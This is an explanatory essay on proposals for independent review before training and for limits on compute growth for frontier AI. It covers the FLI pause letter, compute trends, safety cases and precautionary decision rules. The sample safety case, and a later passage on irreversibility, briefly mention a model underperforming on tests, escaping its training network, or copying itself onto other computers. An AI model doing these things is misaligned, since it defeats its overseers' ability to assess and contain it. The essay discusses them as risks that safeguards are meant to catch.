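# Independent review and compute-growth limits before training the most powerful AI systems: the arguments

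## The proposal and where it came from

Independent review before training and limits on compute growth are two proposed controls on the development of the most powerful AI systems. In an independent review, people outside a company assess its plans for a new model before training starts or passes an agreed stage. A compute-growth limit caps how fast the computing power used to create new models may rise from year to year. Developers could agree to either measure among themselves, or governments could write it into law.

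The two proposals have been paired since February 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put them in one sentence of a statement titled *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans.) The company wrote that at some point it "may be important" for developers to have outsiders review a future system before its training begins, and for the leading projects to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model.

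That sentence is heavily hedged. It contains no date, level of ability, reviewer or number. OpenAI applied "at some point" only to review before training and the compute limit, and was firmer about the proposals in the surrounding sentences. It called independent audits before the release of new systems important, and promised to write more about them within the year. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw one from use. It also thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

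OpenAI's views on how safety improves may explain why it favored waiting to slow down. It believed that people learn to handle AI by using successively stronger versions, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On that view, slowing down early would mean learning less. Yet the company also wrote that a slower takeoff (the climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it) would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably have to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, though it did not specify when those would be.

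In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger who writes often about AI risk, thought the problem was that OpenAI had not said when it would act. He asked his readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Nobody knows how the company would recognise that point, and it would keep pumping oil until then. OpenAI, he wrote, was likewise going to do everything right "at some indefinite point".

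He also thought OpenAI's argument for gradual release implied a much slower pace than the company was keeping. If society needs time to adapt, a developer should release its next model only after people have adjusted to the last one and researchers have learned what they can from it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and had GPT-4 on the way.

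Alexander tried to build the best case for speed now and caution later, and one version of it concerns compute. If researchers found the easy efficiency gains early, further progress would depend on ever larger computers, which are slow and expensive to build and which outsiders can see being built. The world would then have longer with AI only a little smarter than people before anything far smarter arrived. If researchers held back instead, an AI might later find those gains itself and jump ahead without anyone noticing. He was sceptical, partly because so much would have to go right afterwards. The companies racing today would have to become careful just when their lead could earn them the most.

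In its Charter, the company's statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first. A typical condition is that the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked for "firmer trigger-action plans" for this promise, even though it already had a condition. He made no such request about the sentence on review and compute, which has no condition. He read that sentence charitably and guessed that it referred to a new project for outside testing of models.

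Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had commented on a draft at the invitation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His complaint about vagueness concerned a neighbouring sentence, in which OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. In the published version, OpenAI specified that it would change its plans "around continuous deployment", but not when it would do so.

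### The open letter

The missing date came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute quoted OpenAI's sentence in full and replied: "We agree. That point is now." It also put something in front of the quotation that OpenAI had not written, a general rule about when anyone should build powerful AI. Taken apart, the passage contains four claims:

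1. The confidence standard: developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.
2. Proportional confidence: the confidence required should rise with the size of a system's potential effects.
3. Pre-training review: the time for independent review before training has come.
4. Limits on compute growth: the time for the most advanced developers to agree on them has come too.

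The confidence standard and proportional confidence are general rules about justification that could also apply to a new drug or a dam, while pre-training review and compute limits are specific measures. The institute presented all four in one paragraph without explaining how the rules lead to the measures. Each of the four needs its own argument, because a person could accept one without accepting the others. Someone could fully accept the confidence standard and hold that thorough tests of a finished model, before release, are enough to meet it. Someone else could want outside review but see no use in a compute limit.

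### Training, compute and release

A training run is the process that produces a model. Its first stage is called pre-training, although a "pre-training review" takes place before the whole run. In pre-training, developers feed the model a very large body of data, from which it acquires its basic abilities. UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), describes this as the longest and most expensive part of building a large language model. Post-training follows. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well.

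Developers can shift their effort between pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI chose to focus on expanding post-training. A reviewer who looks only at pre-training plans would miss some of what makes a model capable.

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Developers publish the total for only some models. Epoch AI estimates it for others, for example from the hardware and training time or from the cost. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates reported values from estimates.

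According to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second would need roughly two billion years to do that many. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so a developer has quite possibly finished a larger run since without publishing the figure. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models, those at or near the highest capability so far, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months.

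These totals cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute for earlier experiments and for inference, which is running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's 2023 phrase, compute "used for creating new models", could mean the final run alone or include the experiments. A limit on final runs alone would leave out most of the compute that a limit including experiments would cover.

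After training a model, a developer can use it inside the company for months, to write code or help with research on the next model, and release it later or never. Training, internal use and public release are therefore separate points at which someone could demand a check. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a law under which companies would assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release, UA.News reported. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between the end of training and the use of a frontier-advancing model in research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In 2023, OpenAI endorsed audits at the release stage outright but put off independent review before training.

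### The pause

Most people remember the Future of Life Institute's letter for its call on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had only just released, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

A six-month pause ends after six months regardless of what anyone has learned, while the confidence standard lets a developer go ahead when the evidence is good enough, however long that takes. The institute combined the two by asking labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Its footnote to that phrase cites a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems must not pose an unreasonable safety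 risk, which looks like a considerably easier test to pass.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the institute suggested a definition in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market, and would apply to only a very small group of developers. The institute conceded that the wider coordination it wanted would take longer than six months.

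Staff at the institute wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, several researchers at Google's lab DeepMind, and Soares. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023. That count is a weak guide to how many people held all four claims, because the institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with the letter entirely and that pranksters had added false names before it tightened its checks.

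No such pause followed. Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that work on advanced AI was still moving ahead rapidly, though it credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI in public. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote it were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. A year after the letter, its organiser, Anthony Aguirre, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. He now wanted lawmakers to impose safety from outside. Individual developers have since held back their own models. Anthropic, for example, delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, according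 to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Training runs now far exceed the limit the institute wanted to hold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 with somewhat more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the Grok 4 run tens of times larger. One of the letter's best-known signatories runs the company that trained Grok 4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month.

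### From compute to capability

OpenAI returned to the subject two months after the letter with *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They discussed systems dramatically more capable than AGI and suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability may grow each year. A new international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would support such an agreement. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict releases for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The founders wanted no licences or audits below that threshold.

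In February OpenAI had talked about limiting the growth of compute, but in May its founders talked about limiting the growth of capability. A developer can state in advance how much compute it plans to use, but it can measure capability properly only once there is a model to test. Better training methods can also raise capability without any extra compute. The founders still thought that tracking compute and energy use might make the authority workable.

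They again named no trigger. They thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies, and that the world would "eventually" need the authority. They also doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence altogether, since they thought this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. OpenAI has since continued to base its proposals on capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds.

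## What it means to be confident that effects are positive and risks manageable

The open letter states the confidence standard in one sentence without defining any of its terms. Each term has a lenient reading and a strict one, and the choice between them determines whether nearly every new model passes or nearly none does.

The letter doesn't define "positive effects", which could mean that the gains outweigh the losses in total or that nobody ends up worse off. The second reading would rule out nearly every technology, because almost all of them leave someone worse off. The first is too lenient, because a model could pass by enriching hundreds of millions of people while ruining a few million others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up harms and benefits without asking who gets which, or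 whether people took on the risk willingly. A sensible middle reading is that the total must be positive and that no group may suffer severe harm unless it accepted the harm or will be compensated for it.

A risk can be manageable because someone can prevent the harm, contain it or undo it. If a model writes faulty code, programmers can usually find the fault and fix it. If a thief copies the model itself, nobody can take the copy back, so the developer has to prevent the theft. A manageable risk doesn't have to be zero. A nuclear plant, for example, always carries some chance of a radioactive spill. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers remove a hazard if they can and otherwise make it less likely or less severe, after which somebody has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

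A developer's sincere belief is not enough to make confidence "well justified". Just before stating the standard, the Future of Life Institute wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". People outside the company therefore need to be confident too, and they need evidence they can check themselves, such as test results and the methods that produced them.

### Who has to prove what

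A software company can normally build what it likes unless someone proves, up to some threshold, that the product is harmful. Under the confidence standard, the developer has to prove, up to some threshold, that the product is safe before building it. Critics often read this kind of rule as a demand for proof of absolute safety, which nobody could give, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception.

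That makes the threshold very important, but the letter does not contain one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of strict precaution, makes the same point about burdens of proof in general: "everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show".

Requiring a company to demonstrate safety also gives it a reason to run the tests. If it may carry on until someone proves harm, it has a reason not to investigate. I think this argument is stronger for AI than for most products, because the developer holds the model, the training data and the internal test results, and outsiders can hardly prove that a model is dangerous before it exists.

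The confidence standard produces more false alarms, so a developer will sometimes have to hold back a model that would have been harmless. Scientists usually take more care to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there than to avoid missing a real one. A regulator deciding whether a chemical is safe may reasonably do the opposite, because a missed danger can kill people.

### Other rules for risky decisions

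The confidence standard is easy to confuse with three older rules. One is expected-value comparison, in which you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. This doesn't require confidence that the effects will be positive or the risks manageable. An option that will probably turn out badly can still have the highest total if its best outcome is valuable enough.

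The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

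The precautionary principle is meant for cases like this, where evidence is missing. Under its weak form, set out in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection when damage could be serious or irreversible. Sunstein takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high.

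The confidence standard looks most like a strict version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein takes from the lawyer Richard Stewart, under which governments prohibit a potentially very harmful activity unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". The Future of Life Institute's standard is less demanding because it asked only that risks be manageable. The operator of a well-run nuclear plant might be able to show that its risks are manageable, but never that they are negligible.

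Some writers turn precaution into a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare argues for this approach to AI regulation. Maximin can be far too cautious. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6, and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst payoff is one point higher. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet several conditions, including that the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Many people do care about the gains from AI. OpenAI, for example, wrote of "boundless upside" as well as boundless downside.

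Safety engineers in Britain use a different rule, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the improvement is worth, and it can then go ahead with the remaining risk.

An invented example shows how the rules can give different answers. A developer plans to train a model that it expects to bring the world $200 billion in benefits. The worst outcome is a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The developer's staff put the chance of that at 1%, outside experts guess anything from 0.01% to 10%, and nobody has tests that would show which estimate is right. Better security and monitoring would cost $500 million and halve the staff's estimate to 0.5%. A delay of a few months for more testing would cost $15 billion and bring it down to 0.4%.

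| Rule | Verdict, using the staff's 1% |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Train, with the better security, which saves $50 billion in expected losses. Skip the delay, which costs $15 billion and saves $10 billion. |
| Weak precaution | Buy the security despite the doubts about the danger. No answer on whether to train. |
| Strong precaution | Do not train. |
| ALARP | Buy the security and probably accept the delay too, since $15 billion is not grossly more than $10 billion. Then train. |
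| Confidence standard | Do not train yet. The 1% is a guess that outsiders cannot check. |

The expected-value verdict depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. Without safeguards, it changes from positive to negative once that chance exceeds 2%, and experts' guesses fall both above and below 2%. The ALARP calculation also requires a probability, and the rule alone sets no limit on the risk that remains after all reasonable safeguards are in place.

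Under the confidence standard, better evidence could allow training only if it showed that the risk was absent or manageable. If outside reviewers confirmed the 1%, the developer would have a well-justified estimate of a risk that few people would call manageable. Training could go ahead if the reviewers showed instead that the model could not cause the catastrophe, or that the likely harm was a wave of fraud that banks could stop and reimburse. Under Stewart's strict version, though, an appreciable risk of fraud would be enough to block training.

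### Safety cases

Reviewers need something to assess, and in other dangerous industries they often get a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and aviation and defence use them too.

In the usual process, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to make a decision. Everyone treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof is the same as under the confidence standard.

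A safety case differs from a collection of test results because it includes an argument. The argument has one main claim about the outcome, for example that the risk is acceptable. Sub-claims support it that would together make it true, and each sub-claim needs its own evidence. The developer also lists its assumptions and the possible defeaters, meaning facts that would invalidate a step in the argument if true.

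Most published work on AI safety cases concerns release, but Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. A very short case for the hypothetical model might look like this:

- Setting: one training run with a fixed compute budget, on an isolated network. No customers use the model, and staff do not use it for other work.
- Top claim: this run does not create an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
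- Sub-claim A: the model cannot reach systems outside the training network. Evidence: an outside security team tried to get out and reported every attempt.
- Sub-claim B: staff will detect dangerous abilities before these become unmanageable. Evidence: a schedule of tests during the run, and a record of how well the same tests worked on earlier models.
- Sub-claim C: thieves cannot copy the model. Evidence: an independent attempt to steal a dummy file of the same size.
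- Sub-claim D: the company can stop the run and will do so if a test goes badly. Evidence: a rehearsal, and written authority for a named person who does not answer to the product team.
- Assumptions: abilities do not jump sharply between tests, and the run stays within its budget.
- Possible defeaters: the model performs worse in tests than it could, or the security team missed a way out.

A reviewer who distrusts this case can identify which sub-claim she doubts, which she couldn't do if the company had only said that it takes safety seriously. For example, she might accept the evidence for sub-claim A but reject B because the tests are too far apart to catch a sudden jump. The developer can then test more often or make the training run smaller.

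Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for releasing a chatbot, in which they set unacceptable risk at a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They present the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it would be good enough for a real system. A few months of testing probably could not establish such a small probability directly. The case would have to rely mostly on the argument that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the chance of a mistake in that argument could easily be higher than one in ten million.

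The sketch also allows for only a year of expected improvements from better ways of using the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

However, a safety case addresses only whether the risks are acceptable, which is half of the confidence standard. Even a perfect one would not show whether the model's effects are positive, and as far as I can tell, there is no equally established document for that question.

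Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly write about the moment of release, and argue that a finished model is safe because tests have not found anything wrong with it. In aviation and other safety-critical industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument for its safety.

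They also found weaknesses in how AI researchers build their arguments. In one template, a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. A case like that can turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision the company has already made.

The critique supports examining safety before training, when developers can still change the design. But the York group also objects to making separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. My short example would be open to that objection. A developer could address it by maintaining one case throughout the model's life and having reviewers examine it before training and again later.

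The critique also weakens the argument that AI developers should use safety cases because they have worked in other industries. If developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' record is weak evidence that safety cases will work for AI. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective even in those industries, though most practitioners believe they are. Feakins and his co-authors concede that many of the older quantitative methods may not work well for AI. Developers can't choose a model's abilities nearly as precisely as an engineer can choose the thickness of a turbine blade.

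### Objections

No earlier general-purpose technology had to meet a standard like this. Nobody could have shown in advance that electricity or the internet would do more good than harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but eventually rolled back the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking. If officials had demanded well-justified confidence first, we might not have had the internet or the encryption that makes it safe to use.

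One answer is that the standard applies to particular systems. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and works, though chemistry as a whole never had to pass such a test. The Future of Life Institute aimed its letter at only a few developers. The early internet's harms were also mostly repairable, so it might well have passed the manageable-risk test. OpenAI accepted in 2023 that its decisions would need "much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies", so precedent is a weak defence for OpenAI at least.

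I think the objection is right about the demand for positive effects, though, because a developer can't foresee what hundreds of millions of people will do with a general-purpose model. The standard is much more defensible if it requires strong evidence about catastrophic risks and only a reasonable expectation of overall benefit.

Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. If a government bans a technology that might kill people, people whom the technology would have saved might die. He argues that people who find the principle useful are looking at only some of the risks, often because losses bother them more than missed gains or because a vivid danger comes easily to mind. Refusing to train an AI model also carries risks, since it could delay a medicine or a defence against cyberattacks.

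Defenders of the principle reply that this objection works only if any risk at all triggers the principle and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle would forbid. A defender of the confidence standard can add that a developer that waits can usually train the model later, while after a catastrophe there may be no second attempt. Waiting can still do harm, and it would fail Steel's test if that harm were catastrophic.

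Sunstein is also less hostile to the standard than his slogan suggests. He calls the weak versions sensible and wants governments to match their response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. On that approach, somebody has to bring evidence of danger before a government can stop a training run, so the remaining disagreement is about who has to produce evidence first.

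OpenAI's case for gradual deployment is harder to answer because, if it is right, nobody could gain enough confidence beforehand. The company wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes planning in a vacuum difficult. Releasing weaker systems first would let people find problems while they were still small, and keep humanity from having only one chance to get things right. A developer that waited for proof before every step might never learn what it needed to know.

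This is a good argument for gathering evidence from use, and a developer can put that evidence in its safety case. Experience with one model is some reason for confidence in a slightly stronger one, but only while mistakes are survivable and visible, and while the next model fails in roughly the ways the last one did. If a stronger model can do things the weaker one couldn't, a year of trouble-free use of the weaker model is little evidence about the risks of those new abilities. OpenAI also said that it would operate as if the risks were existential. If it means that, there must be some step it would not take just to find out what happens, and the confidence standard applies to that step.

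Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can work out the risks of AI before people use it. They favour resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report software flaws, and help hospitals and power grid operators defend themselves. These measures work whichever company built the dangerous model, and they keep working after a model leaks. By contrast, a rule that depends on a few developers holding back can fail all at once when training becomes cheaper.

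They also object on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their 2026 essay describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and so harder to justify: it restricts activity before harm has occurred, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal government. The confidence standard clearly has the first feature. It has the second when the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, but much less so when the danger is that the developer's own system will behave in unintended ways. It would not have the third if a legislature passed it into law.

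Building resilience can help meet the confidence standard, because whether a risk is manageable depends partly on how well society can cope with it. A country that screens DNA orders can safely accept models that a less prepared country could not. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that precaution is sometimes warranted, that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They had earlier acknowledged that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

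Much of the disagreement comes down to how seriously you take catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements settled the question. Supporters of limits can reply that measuring the asteroid did not make it more dangerous, whereas training a much more powerful model to find out whether it is safe may create the danger the developer wants to measure.

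## Why greater potential effects call for greater confidence

Under the Future of Life Institute's rule of proportional confidence, the required confidence should rise with a system's potential effects. Few people would object to this rule, but it doesn't follow from the simplest way of weighing a risk.

Suppose a developer can either build a system or leave it unbuilt. If things go well, the world gains a benefit B. If they go badly, it suffers a loss L. Leaving the system unbuilt changes nothing. If p is the probability that things go well, the expected value of building is pB − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when

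p > L/(B + L)

If the possible loss equals the benefit, the developer needs to be more than 50% sure of success. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the developer needs to be more than 90% sure, and if it is 999 times the benefit, more than 99.9% sure.

However, the required confidence depends only on the ratio of L to B. A tool that would gain or lose a company $1 million needs a 50% chance of success, and so does a system that would gain or lose the world $1 trillion. The letter's phrase "potential effects" covers good effects as well as bad ones. If the benefits grow in proportion to the losses, the required confidence stays the same, and if they grow faster, it falls. Someone who expects the benefits of more powerful AI to grow faster than its dangers could use the same formula to argue for less caution.

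The case for proportional confidence therefore needs another premise. The most obvious is that potential losses grow faster than potential benefits, perhaps because at some point the worst outcome becomes the death of everyone. Whether you accept this depends on how large you think the benefits could be, and people disagree enormously about that. Three other possible premises concern irreversible losses, risk aversion, and people who never agreed to take the risk.

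### Losses that nobody can undo

The formula compares building now with never building, but a developer can usually also wait, learn more and then decide. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines this choice for natural environments that nobody can restore after development. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applies similar reasoning to a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who use average outcomes and ignore what they might learn later will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

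A small extension of the formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that waiting costs a share d of the benefit, and that research in the meantime reveals for certain whether the system is safe. A developer that waits will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth p(1 − d)B. Building at once is better only when

p > L/(dB + L)

The full benefit B has shrunk to dB, the part that the delay would cost. If the delay costs 5% of the benefit, the required probabilities rise sharply:

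| Possible loss | Build now or never | Build now or wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | 95.2% |
| 9 times the benefit | 90% | 99.4% |
| 999 times the benefit | 99.9% | 99.995% |

For example, suppose success would bring a benefit of $100 billion, failure would cause a loss of $900 billion, and the chance of success is 95%. Building at once passes the 90% test and has an expected value of $50 billion, but waiting is worth $90.25 billion. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value". The first is what learning is worth to someone who is going to wait anyway, which is $45 billion in this example. The second is the net advantage of waiting over building at once, which is $40.25 billion because the delay has an expected cost of $4.75 billion.

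Real research won't reveal for certain whether a system is safe. If it catches only half of the dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one, the required probability in the middle row falls from 99.4% to 98.9%, still far above 90%. If the developer learns nothing, though, waiting has drawbacks and no advantage. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition for this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A pause without any safety research would fail that condition.

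Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a treatment is available. That harm is counted in d. If waiting would lose the whole benefit, d is 100% and the formula reduces to the original one.

The result is also less general than it looks. The early proofs apply better to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to start a particular training run, than to choices about how much compute to use. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between the present and the future.

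Even when waiting is an option, the confidence required depends only on the ratio of benefit to loss and on how much is lost by delay. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to require more confidence before any irreversible step, even a small one. It supports requiring confidence in proportion to the potential effects only if larger effects are usually harder to undo, which is plausible for AI. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon, but it couldn't withdraw a model that had copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers.

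### Risk aversion and consent

Risk-averse people need more confidence to take a gamble as the stakes rise, even when the potential benefits and losses grow in proportion. Someone who would bet $10 on a coin toss may refuse to bet their house at much better odds.

Economists often model this by valuing wealth by its logarithm, so that halving your wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. Under this model, even if you always stand to gain or lose the same amount, larger bets need a higher chance of winning to be worth taking. You need a 50.3% chance if you stake 1% of your wealth, 63% if you stake half, 78% if you stake 90%, and 87% if you stake 99%.

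The effect is negligible for small stakes, and a government can often make stakes small by spreading a loss. If a bridge project fails, millions of taxpayers each lose a few dollars. But nobody can spread the loss from a catastrophe that affects everyone. How averse a society should be to such a loss is a value judgement, and a logarithm is only one way to express it, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that larger potential losses call for greater confidence.

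Consent matters partly because developers don't bear the whole loss. Suppose success would bring a company $1 trillion and bring nobody else anything, while a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so it would go ahead if it were more than 50% confident of success. Counting the world's whole loss raises the threshold to about 91%. Neither figure includes any extra allowance for people who never agreed to the risk.

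Second, many people think it is worse to expose a stranger to a danger than to accept the same danger yourself. Similarly, the draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The limit for workers is presumably higher partly because they chose the job and are paid for it.

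Patients who would die without a new medicine didn't agree to that risk either. Someone who thinks withholding a benefit is as bad as causing a harm will find this argument weak. For everyone else, it supports requiring confidence in proportion to a system's potential effects, to the extent that more powerful systems can harm more people who had no say.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In some industries, regulators already ask for lower probabilities of failure when the consequences are worse. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document from the American aviation regulator, divides failures of an airliner's systems into classes. The figures are averages and give only the order of magnitude:

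| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

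The limit of one in a billion applies to each type of failure, and an airliner has many. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the number as a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, divided among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. For each of these conditions, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure over a 30-year life.

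The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability alone, because the calculation may be wrong. As a rule, it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is. It also counts failures with a common cause as one failure, so a manufacturer can't claim a tiny overall risk by multiplying several small probabilities when the same fault could disable every safeguard.

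Nuclear regulators use curves that relate the frequency of accidents to their consequences. F. R. Farmer proposed one for radioactive releases in 1967, and Beattie (1975) used it to calculate the highest risk to any individual living near a reactor. Under the draft British principles, accidents that could give someone outside the site a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts (a unit of radiation exposure) should happen no more than once in 10 years. The limit is once in 100 years for doses of 10 to 100 millisieverts, once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000, and once in 100,000 years for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Operators estimate these risks early. For example, EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor design covers both the dose bands and accidents with more than 100 deaths.

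Between most of these bands, the permitted frequency falls tenfold when the dose rises tenfold. If harm is proportional to dose, the expected harm stays about the same, so the limits aren't extra strict on large accidents. A regulator especially averse to large accidents would make the permitted frequency fall faster than the dose rises. The limit for accidents causing 100 or more deaths is also no stricter at 10,000 deaths, although the Office for Nuclear Regulation separately wants operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" large or early releases.

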